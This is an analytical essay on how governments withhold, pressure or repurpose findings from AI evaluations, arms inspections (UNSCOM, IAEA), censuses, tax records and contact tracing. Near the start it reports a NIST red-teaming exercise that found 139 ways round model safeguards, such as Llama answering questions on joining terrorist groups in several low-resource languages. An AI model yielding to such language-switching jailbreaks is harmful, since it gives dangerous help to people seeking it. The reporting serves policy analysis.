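An agency can also exert control by withholding findings. Customers keep using a system without knowing its weaknesses, and the agency can still publish the findings later.

In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a two-day red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers attacked systems including Meta's Llama model and a video-avatar generator from the company Synthesia. They found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The exercise also tested the institute's own guidance on AI risks and showed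 that some of the guidance's categories were too vague to use.

The institute never published the completed report. Several people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. The institute and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The exercise and the missing report are documented, but the reason for withholding it comes from unnamed sources.

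The institute could have justified withholding the working prompts on security grounds, but it could still have described the kinds of failure. Company representatives attended the exercise and could learn from it, but other developers with the same weaknesses and people choosing which system to buy could not.

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the executive order on frontier models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times. Officials had also told the centre to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The story relies on people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working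 closely together and praised Cairncross's work.

CAISI kept testing models and sharing results inside the government, but the results stopped reaching customers and outside researchers. Some people in the administration saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over evaluation. OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve the centre's powers.

The halt in publication also affects the balance of power between officials and developers. Companies can no longer cite an official report when their models test well, and an unpublished poor result gives a company reason to stay on good terms with the officials who know about it. There is no public evidence that officials have exploited this, but two of the conditions for coercion, private information and discretion, now apply to more of the government's findings than when CAISI was publishing them.

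### Tests of political content

A test of political content gives the examiner more discretion than a hacking test, because the result depends on what the examiner considers acceptable, whereas both sides can usually check whether a model got into a network.

China requires a security assessment before a company can offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion. The rules, in force since August 2023, forbid content that undermines state power and require services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard explains how to test for this. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions and tests the chatbot on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. To keep a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything political, it must refuse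 no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Each of these two sets must contain at least 500 questions.

The regulator also runs its own tests, which makes the system less predictable than the numbers make it look. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024, citing people involved, that officials were putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies. An employee at one company said that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that passing took months of guesswork and adjustment. A company that has to guess what the regulator wants is safest censoring more than the written rules require. All three conditions for coercion are present, although the regulator may never need to make an explicit threat.

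The American counterpart, President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to federal purchases. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favour. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor fails to correct a model that breaks these principles, the vendor must pay the cost of removing it.

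The order does not set a pass mark or a list of questions. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing their system prompts, evaluations or other documents, and guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 tells agencies to ask for model or system cards. Disclosure is a lighter burden than a political examination, and a company can avoid it by not selling to the government. But disclosure puts the developer's own test results in front of an official who can cancel the contract and has wide latitude to decide what counts as neutral. An evaluation that found a model leaning left on some questions would help engineers correct it, but a developer with large federal contracts might now hesitate to run one.

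Officials can also pressure a company over a test run by an outside group. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after one such group reported that several chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The companies could easily answer the finding, because the ranking was an opinion and the group had published its results, but they still had to deal with an official who could investigate them.

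Governments also influence results by deciding what evaluators look for. The AI Action Plan calls for more red-teaming but orders the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, as The Decoder notes. The researchers in Arlington had used guidance based on that framework to decide what to attack. Evaluators using the revised version will have less reason to test for those topics, and officials will have fewer findings about them to publish or suppress.

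## Inspection data used to choose military targets

Inspection records can also help a government decide what to bomb. From 1991 to 1998, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In December 1998, the United States and Britain attacked Iraq, and many of their targets belonged to the security services that the inspectors had been studying. Iran now accuses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, of similarly helping Israel. The evidence for this is much weaker, but Iranian officials still raise such suspicions when they refuse inspectors access to bombed nuclear sites.

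### What UNSCOM knew

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, and said it would lift its embargo on Iraqi oil only when Iraq had given up its banned weapons. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that more than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years. They had the right to enter any site, take samples and documents, and destroy what they found. They put cameras in more than 300 factories and research centres and logged how much electricity the sites used. Governments gave them photographs from U-2 spy planes and access to defectors.

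These records were most useful when combined. When a defector claimed to have worked at a factory, inspectors asked him to describe it and name his colleagues, then compared his answers with their files. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, thought no government could have done this (Duelfer (2000), in *Interview with Charles Duelfer*).

In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, who ran Iraq's weapons programmes and was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected. Iraq's later disclosures convinced the inspectors that it had an organised system for hiding weapons and documents. UNSCOM's spokesman recalled that the people who ran this system came mostly from the intelligence services and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected Saddam (Buchanan (2001), in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview*). From 1996 the inspectors therefore studied the guards' offices, barracks and radio traffic. Information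 about those buildings could be used to find hidden documents or to bomb Saddam's bodyguards.

Governments supplied and paid UNSCOM's professional staff. Each staff member signed a contract promising to take no instructions from outside governments and to share nothing without permission. When an interviewer asked how much information these people passed back to governments, Duelfer answered, "Frankly, a lot." The strongest penalty UNSCOM could impose on offenders was sending them home. Duelfer said it was up to national governments whether to use the information for other purposes.

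### Listening to Saddam's guards

American intelligence agencies used the mission to eavesdrop on Iraq in two ways, and only one of them is officially confirmed.

In January 1999, US officials acknowledged the first operation. Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman described it in a *Washington Post* article, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, had suggested carrying commercial radio scanners into Iraq to hear guards warn weapons sites that inspectors were coming. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, approved the idea in 1996. Inspectors recorded the coded messages and hand-delivered the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

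UNSCOM soon had trouble getting the results. In September 1996 Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA that the commission had received no data from its first three missions, according to a memo quoted by Gellman (1999). In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. Automatic receivers picked out the frequencies that interested the NSA and relayed the signals by satellite to its headquarters. US officials said they gave everything relevant to banned weapons to Duelfer and to Richard Butler, Ekeus's successor. The United States kept the rest, including material that might help it destabilise Saddam's government. UNSCOM could not tell whether the division was fair, and its officials became so suspicious that the Americans let them inspect raw material at the NSA.

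The evidence for the second operation comes from unnamed sources. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending its camera pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. In a later article, published on March 2, Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Those messages were useful to American military planners but generally had nothing to do with banned weapons.

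Gellman's sources said the CIA told Duelfer, but not Ekeus or Butler, about the antennas. One US official said the agencies did not want to depend on a multinational body for access to Iraqi communications. Ekeus did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. Spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat the government's earlier denials.

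### The December 1998 target list

Iraq banned inspections on August 5, 1998 and monitoring on October 31, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign, on December 16. According to the Arms Control Association, they fired about 415 cruise missiles and flew 650 sorties, with the stated aim of weakening Iraq's weapons programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours.

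A month later the defence analyst William Arkin published a breakdown of the target list in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), using US military figures.

| Category in the US list | Targets | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 |
| Command and control, including palaces and ministries | 20 | 18 |
| Security for weapons of mass destruction | 18 | 18 |
| Weapons industry and production | 12 | 12 |
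| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 |
| Economic | 1 | 1 |

Despite its name, the third category consisted of the headquarters, barracks and computer centre of the organisations that kept Saddam in power. UNSCOM had investigated several of these organisations for hiding weapons. Arkin counted nearly half of the 100 targets as regime targets, and only 13 as facilities linked to chemical or biological weapons or missiles.

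Arkin also claimed, more specifically, that the folders UNSCOM compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. He had been in touch with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning, but he named no source for this claim. The overlap between what the inspectors investigated and the targets supports it, but the United States had bombed some of the same sites in 1991 and had its own satellites, spy planes and intercepts. No published document appears to show which targets the United States could not have found without UNSCOM.

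General Anthony Zinni, who commanded US forces in the region, allowed only targets that his staff had identified with a high degree of certainty, which made inspection data more valuable. The suspected missile factories qualified because all of them were under UNSCOM's cameras and inspectors had listed the equipment that Iraq could not replace. The planners left out suspected chemical and biological production sites because they could not locate them precisely enough. Iraq therefore lost factories that it had let inspectors monitor but kept any sites it had hidden well. Other governments could conclude that being open with inspectors makes their sites easier to target.

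### Admissions, denials and the end of inspections

US officials changed their account within days of the first press reports in January 1999. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that on January 6 officials acknowledged the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors, but described it as a by-product and denied any joint effort to overthrow Saddam. By January 8 they had also confirmed the radio intercepts. They argued that the UN had asked governments in its resolutions to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same units to guard its leader and hide its weapons.

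Because of this overlap, which Ekeus had warned Security Council members about in early 1997, the listening collected information about Saddam's security. A rule could still have required the NSA to delete whatever UNSCOM did not need, but Washington was free to keep it for its own use. Officials said the extra information proved to be of little value.

The White House gave a vaguer answer to the March report about hidden antennas. A spokesman said everything the United States had done was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether the commission had known about the operation, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* Butler, Ekeus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about it. In 2002 Ekeus said the Americans had wanted information outside UNSCOM's mandate, including Saddam's movements, which "could be of interest if one were to target him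 personally", according to BBC News.

Some people close to UNSCOM think critics have exaggerated the spying. Buchanan said he did not know how much of the accusations was true, but that they did an injustice to thousands of people who had done dangerous work honestly. When his interviewer, Jean Krasno, said that her own book on UNSCOM had found no evidence of spying, he replied that it depended on the definition. It is documented that the United States kept information obtained through a UN operation for its own purposes, which counts as repurposing. The claim that it used this information to choose bombing targets rests on Arkin's unnamed contacts and on the resemblance between the two sets of sites.

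UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. The press reports cannot have caused the breakdown, because Iraq had stopped cooperating before they appeared, but they made it harder to restart inspections. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that in March a UN panel recommended a tougher monitoring system that would use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments.

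The Security Council set up a replacement, UNMOVIC, in December 1999. Its inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002 and left the following March, shortly before the American-led invasion. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* records a different allegation from this period, that governments had not given the inspectors all the useful intelligence they held.

### Iran's accusation against the IAEA

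For more than a decade, Iran has accused the IAEA of leaking information. Attackers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a bombing and then become head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the IAEA's annual conference in September 2012 that terrorists and saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. In June 2025 Iranian state media published documents that they said Iranian intelligence had obtained from Israel. The media claimed the documents showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists whom Israel later killed. On June 13 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, including Abbasi. The United States joined the bombing nine days later.

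Nobody outside Iran is publicly known to have authenticated the documents, and Israel had other ways to learn the names. In 2018 its agents stole a large archive of nuclear records from a warehouse in Tehran. Some names were also public, because a Security Council resolution of March 2007 listed Abbasi for sanctions, along with Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist killed in 2020. The resolution noted that Iran had refused the IAEA's request to interview Fakhrizadeh. Inspection work had helped to draw attention to him, but through an official list that anyone could read.

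Iranian officials also blamed a report that the IAEA issued in May 2025, which led the agency's board to declare Iran in breach of its obligations on June 12, the day before the attack. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, stood by the report and denied that it had given diplomatic cover for military action. His denial does not address the separate accusation that the agency leaked names. The agency's agreement with Iran requires it to protect confidential information, but that does not prove that every employee complied.

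The effect on inspections is much clearer than the evidence of a leak. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, and the inspectors left. A partial agreement that September collapsed two months later, and a second war began on February 28, 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited the nuclear power plant at Bushehr in September 2026 but have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025. On November 15 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war was over for good. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he suspected the real purpose of a visit was to assess how well American weapons had worked.

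Gharibabadi offered no evidence of that motive, but his worry does not depend on it. An inspector who found out whether the uranium had survived would also find out whether the bombs had reached it. If the inspector reported this to the agency's member governments, the United States would read it.

Iran faces the same difficulty with a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, because it cannot let inspectors verify the plant without giving them its location, which an enemy could learn and use to bomb it. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due the next day, but the Israeli attack prevented the visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is (Libnanews' *Iran* (2026)).

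Without access, the IAEA cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which it last located in the bombed facilities. It estimates that this uranium could make up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency reported in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This does not prove that Iran has a weapons programme. The agency's board had already referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

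### When inspections cost more than the deal

Iran's position fits a general theory of why countries so rarely agree to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to assure a rival that a country is complying, but not so much that it endangers that country. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, and the two sides keep arming even though a deal would be cheaper.

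In a hypothetical example, two rival states consider a ban on a weapon. A state that cheats gains 10 but loses 40 if caught. If the chance of being caught is *p*, its expected gain from cheating is 10 − 40*p*, which falls to zero when *p* is 25%. Inspections therefore have to catch at least a quarter of violations to remove the incentive to cheat. But the rival also learns more about where to strike when inspections are more thorough. Suppose the deal is worth 5 to the host before counting this exposure, which lowers its value by 24*p*. When *p* is 25%, the exposure lowers the value by 6, so the host is better off without the deal.

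| Chance of detection | Expected gain from cheating | Cost of exposure | Host's net gain from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| 50% | −10 | 12 | −7 |

At an inspection level of 10%, the host would accept the inspections but would do better by cheating, so its rival would not sign. At 25%, the host would have no reason to cheat, but it would lose more from exposure than it would gain from the deal. No level of inspection satisfies both states. If the deal were worth 8 to the host instead of 5, the host would come out 2 ahead at 25%.

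The states could also change the other numbers. Better inspection methods might halve the harm from exposure, so that the harm at 25% detection would be only 3. Doubling the penalty to 80 would have the same effect, because inspectors would then need to catch only one violation in eight. But the penalty may be an air strike, and a rival's ability to strike accurately makes the host more afraid of what the inspectors record, even as it makes the threat more convincing.

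Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of all global arming over two centuries. The Cold War also shows how the obstacle can shrink. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements until the early 1970s, when the two sides relied on satellites and other remote monitoring instead. Each side could already use these methods without the other's permission, so a treaty based on them exposed little new information.

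After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in Iraq and concluded that it had destroyed its undeclared chemical stock in 1991. Many of the guards who blocked inspectors in the late 1990s were therefore protecting Saddam and his secrets rather than an arsenal. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, because Iraq could have proved it was disarmed only by letting inspectors into the organisations that kept Saddam alive.

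*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) stresses that Iraq feared punishment for the past cheating that full disclosure would reveal, and that its leaders struggled to make their own officials cooperate. Both explanations can be true. The target list of December 1998 supports the view that Iraq feared inspections would expose it to attack, but Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991, long before the operations that became public in 1999.

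Iraq is an unusual case because it had lost a war and the Security Council imposed the inspections on it. In 1999 the State Department's spokesman argued for this reason that UNSCOM was no precedent for other arms control, which is voluntary. But countries can refuse to join voluntary agreements, so fear of exposure may matter even more in those negotiations.

### Inspecting data centres

Some researchers want countries to agree on limits for the most powerful AI systems. An agreement might cap the computing power used to train a model, or forbid wide release before safety tests. Each country would then need to check what the others were doing in their data centres, which house the specialised chips that AI systems run on.

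A government might want to attack a rival's data centres. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would try to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. The measures they discuss range from covertly degrading training runs to physically attacking data centres. A state that took the paper seriously would hesitate to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres, because what they learned could help the rival plan an attack.

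*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists what inspectors might check: chip identifiers, logs of chip activity, total computing power, security measures and records of training. No such inspections exist yet, so the last column of this table gives only possible uses.

| Record | What it would help to verify | How it could help sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Location and total computing power | The site stays under an agreed limit | Choosing which site to attack |
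| Chip identifiers and suppliers' documents | Nobody has diverted chips to a hidden site | Tampering with replacement parts before delivery |
| Chip activity logs | The chips did the work their owner declared | Timing an attack to ruin a long training run |
| Security measures | The operator protects the model as agreed | Planning a break-in |
| Training records | The training followed the rules | Copying the method or corrupting the data |

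A data centre's location adds the least risk, because large sites are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, proposes using satellite and infrared images to find undeclared data centres. The internal layout would be more useful to an attacker. A satellite might show a building's cooling equipment, but an inspector could learn which power line or pump the whole site depends on.

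Some proposals would limit what inspections reveal to a potential attacker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military installations, so that inspectors see nothing else. This would protect neighbouring sites, but it would also let an attacker strike the AI data centre with less risk to bystanders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests inspecting only the largest clusters of chips. This would spare most companies but do little to protect the largest sites, which a rival would most want to sabotage.

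*Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites a precedent in nuclear arms treaties that allow a fixed number of tightly scripted visits, during which inspectors count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way and learn little about what the chips compute. That count might be enough to check a cap on computing power, but checking a rule about safety tests would require more information, because identical chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather.

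Baker and colleagues would rely on several largely independent checks, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protected channels for whistleblowers. In the invented example, these checks could together reach 25% detection without any one inspection being very intrusive. But a government that received all the results might still be able to assemble a detailed picture. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues argue that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without giving up their most sensitive secrets, but only after more research and development. Much of their case depends on equipment that can confirm a fact without showing inspectors the underlying data.

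Most of that equipment has not been built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that if governments need a system soon, low-tech methods will be critical, including people and cameras inside the buildings, as in Iraq. An agreement reached in a hurry would therefore probably expose data centres more than one reached after better tools were ready.

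## Records about people used for policing and persuasion

UNSCOM's inspectors studied Saddam Hussein's guards because they were looking for weapons. AI companies also collect records about people while looking for something else, and police, courts and political campaigns can use those records.

Red-teamers leave the most incriminating records. These link a person's name, and often a background check or payment account, to a long series of requests, such as for help growing a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's network, that would look criminal to anyone who did not know their purpose. Volunteers in the hypothetical test left similar records with both the evaluator and the developer.

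Developers run automated filters over conversations to catch misuse, which creates records about ordinary users. They can keep flagged conversations longer than others. Under its 2025 privacy terms, Anthropic normally removed a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days, but it could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven years.

Other tests measure how well a model changes people's minds. Researchers record a volunteer's opinion, have the model argue with the volunteer, then record the opinion again. The results show which arguments worked on which people, information that would be as useful to a campaign manager as to a regulator.

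People usually supply such records under some promise about how they will be used. AI companies have made these promises for only a few years, but governments have made and broken them for much longer.

### The 1940 census

In 1940 the US Census Bureau told its census takers to explain that answers were "STRICTLY CONFIDENTIAL", would be seen only by sworn census employees and would harm nobody, according to the Leventhal Map & Education Center's *Data comes from people*. A 1929 act already limited answers to statistical purposes and banned any use of them "to the detriment" of the people they described.

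President Taft proclaimed in 1910 that nobody could be harmed by answering the census. During the First World War, officials argued that the proclamation was not legally binding and used the 1910 answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*).

The FBI and military intelligence asked for access to individual census answers in late 1939. The census director, William Lane Austin, objected, and the Roosevelt administration dropped the idea, partly because granting access might make people less willing to answer the 1940 census. Early in 1941, after the presidential election, the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J.C. Capt, began working to lift the secrecy rule within days of taking over. Anderson and Seltzer stress in *Discussion* that the bureau's own leadership, not Congress,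 started the repeal.

Capt's bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House. After the attack on Pearl Harbor he proposed an executive order, which also failed. He succeeded with an amendment to the Second War Powers Act, which became law in March 1942. Section 1402 let the Commerce Secretary give any agency any record in his department, "now or hereafter", for use in the war. That included answers people had given two years earlier under the old promise of confidentiality.

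The bureau gave the Army much of its help without the new law. It provided tables that counted people of Japanese descent block by block in California and six other states. The tables contained no names, so the bureau considered them lawful. But they showed where the people the Army wanted were most likely to live, as Kenneth Prewitt, who later ran the bureau, explains in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*. The government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. Anderson and Seltzer call such tables "meso data", meaning counts for areas small enough that someone could use them to find a vulnerable group.

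The release of individual names took much longer to prove, and the bureau denied it for decades. From 1960 it cited its supposed refusal to give the War Department names in 1942 as proof of its reliability, according to Okamura's *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*. Anderson and Seltzer found no record of a release in the bureau's archives, so they searched the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled letters between departments.

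Those files showed that on August 4, 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the Census Bureau for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, was investigating a threat against President Roosevelt. The bureau complied within seven days, and its memos carried Capt's initials, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The man who had made the threat was already in a mental hospital. The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* reports 76 people on the list, some as young as one, while HeraldNet reports 79.

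Seltzer thought the speed of the reply suggested a well-established route. The researchers have documented other releases, including nine involving business records, but they found no other list of Japanese Americans' names. They also do not know whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the Washington list. Charles Louis Kincannon, a former census director, accused them of treating disorganised archives as a sign of conspiracy (Kincannon (2009), in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*). The 1943 correspondence survives, though, and Prewitt, who had apologised in 2000 for the block tables, called the new evidence convincing.

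The 1943 release was legal because Congress had lifted census secrecy through Section 1402. That section lapsed in 1947 and secrecy returned. A stricter statute now protects census records.

### Tax returns and immigration enforcement

Immigrants without legal status can file US tax returns, and for decades the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) assured them that it would not use their information for immigration enforcement. Congress had tightened the privacy rules for tax returns in 1976, after the Watergate scandal. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and several IRS officials quit.

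The agreement between the IRS and ICE relied on an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. An investigator who uses the exception must already have the person's name and address, which keeps investigators from using IRS records to find people. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million taxpayers, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026). In August 2025 the IRS sent back about 47,000 addresses, many of them for requests that lacked a proper address.

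| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2025 | Federal district court, Washington | Blocked the sharing; the August transfer probably broke the law |
| February 5, 2026 | Federal district court, Massachusetts | Barred ICE from using the data it already held |
| February 24, 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Declined to suspend the agreement in a separate case |
| February 26, 2026 | Federal district court, Washington | The IRS broke the law for tens of thousands of taxpayers |
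| September 8, 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Unanimously upheld the November block |

The D.C. Circuit's two decisions are compatible. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* separates challenges to the agreement from challenges to the IRS's procedure for answering requests. The IRS had promised in the agreement to follow the secrecy law, but when it answered requests it filled in addresses that ICE did not have.

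Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts found ICE was not "organizationally capable" of separating data for criminal cases from data for civil enforcement, which includes most deportations. A use restriction does little if the recipient cannot tell which records it covers. According to FindLaw, the judge also told ICE to give her ruling to the employee whose computer held the data.

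The government appealed, arguing in a June brief that the Massachusetts order was improper and was hindering criminal investigations (Sikes, 2026, *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE*). In September, an appeals court left the Washington block in place (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The judges warned that officials face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure, according to FedScoop.

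The groups that sued in Massachusetts argued that the agreement discourages immigrants from filing. No published count appears to isolate this effect. In 2025 Yale's Budget Lab projected a loss of about $313 billion in tax revenue over ten years, with a range of $147 billion to $479 billion. The forecast depends on assumptions about how people will react. A fall in returns would be hard to attribute to the agreement, because deportations and job losses also reduce filing.

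### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones running the app, and later small tokens, exchanged Bluetooth signals with nearby devices. According to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore's contact-tracing app can be used by police*, the government had promised to use the data only for contact tracing.

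On January 4, 2021, a minister told Singapore's Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which covers any data relevant to a criminal investigation (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*). Officials had overlooked this existing power when they promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. Ministers also disclosed that the police had already used the data in a murder investigation. By then more than 70% of people had joined TraceTogether, partly because they expected to need the app or token in public places, according to MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data*.

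The government admitted its error four days later. In February it brought in a law, summarised in Smart Nation Singapore's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence. Ministers gave Parliament a scenario for each category and asked whether members would deny the police the data in such a case. That is a strong argument about any single murder, but it takes less account of the next epidemic, when officials will again need people to trust them.

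In September, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) reported that from February to August the police had not used the data in investigations. Public trust is harder to judge because most venues had started to require the app or token, so people could not easily stop using it. Singapore shut the system down in 2023 and deleted its data, except the records from the murder case.

### Cambridge Analytica and the study of persuasion

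A company can lose control of research data without a government order. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about users' friends, so the app gathered data on as many as 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate.

Kogan's company passed profiles to the parent group of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then Donald Trump's. Facebook said Kogan had presented the app as a research tool. Kogan replied that he had changed its terms to allow commercial use and that Facebook had not objected. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015 and accepted assurances that the recipients had deleted the data. The public found out in March 2018, and the US Federal Trade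 Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for privacy failures.

The transfer is well documented, but its effect on voters is doubtful. Britain's data-protection regulator examined the company's files and reported in 2020 that the company used mostly standard methods, that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its training data, and that some of its staff were sceptical. Political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. The best evidence that targeting works comes from adverts for consumer products, which people choose less carefully than a president. In a 2017 study that reached 3.5 million people, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that matching adverts to personality raised clicks by up to 40% and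 purchases by up to 50%, compared with mismatched adverts.

AI systems have revived the question of whether personal data makes persuasion more effective, because they can argue with each person separately. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few facts about its opponents in online debates, such as their age and politics. When GPT-4 and human debaters were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. A larger 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that personal tailoring added little. Training the models to persuade helped far more, increasing their effect by up to 51%. Part of that training used records of earlier conversations to teach a program to predict which reply was most likely to change someone's mind.

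The second study suggests that a campaign might gain little from names and personality scores, but could train a more persuasive model on thousands of conversations recorded with each person's opinion before and after. Deleting the names would protect the volunteers' privacy but leave the conversations just as useful for training. There is no public evidence that a campaign has obtained such records from a safety test.

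### When developers call the police

OpenAI announced in August 2025 that its staff review conversations in which users appear to plan violence, and may tell the police if they see an imminent threat of serious harm to others. At the time, it said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI sent about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025. By contrast, *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) explains that for threats of violence, American and Canadian law permits companies to disclose personal information in an emergency but does not require it.

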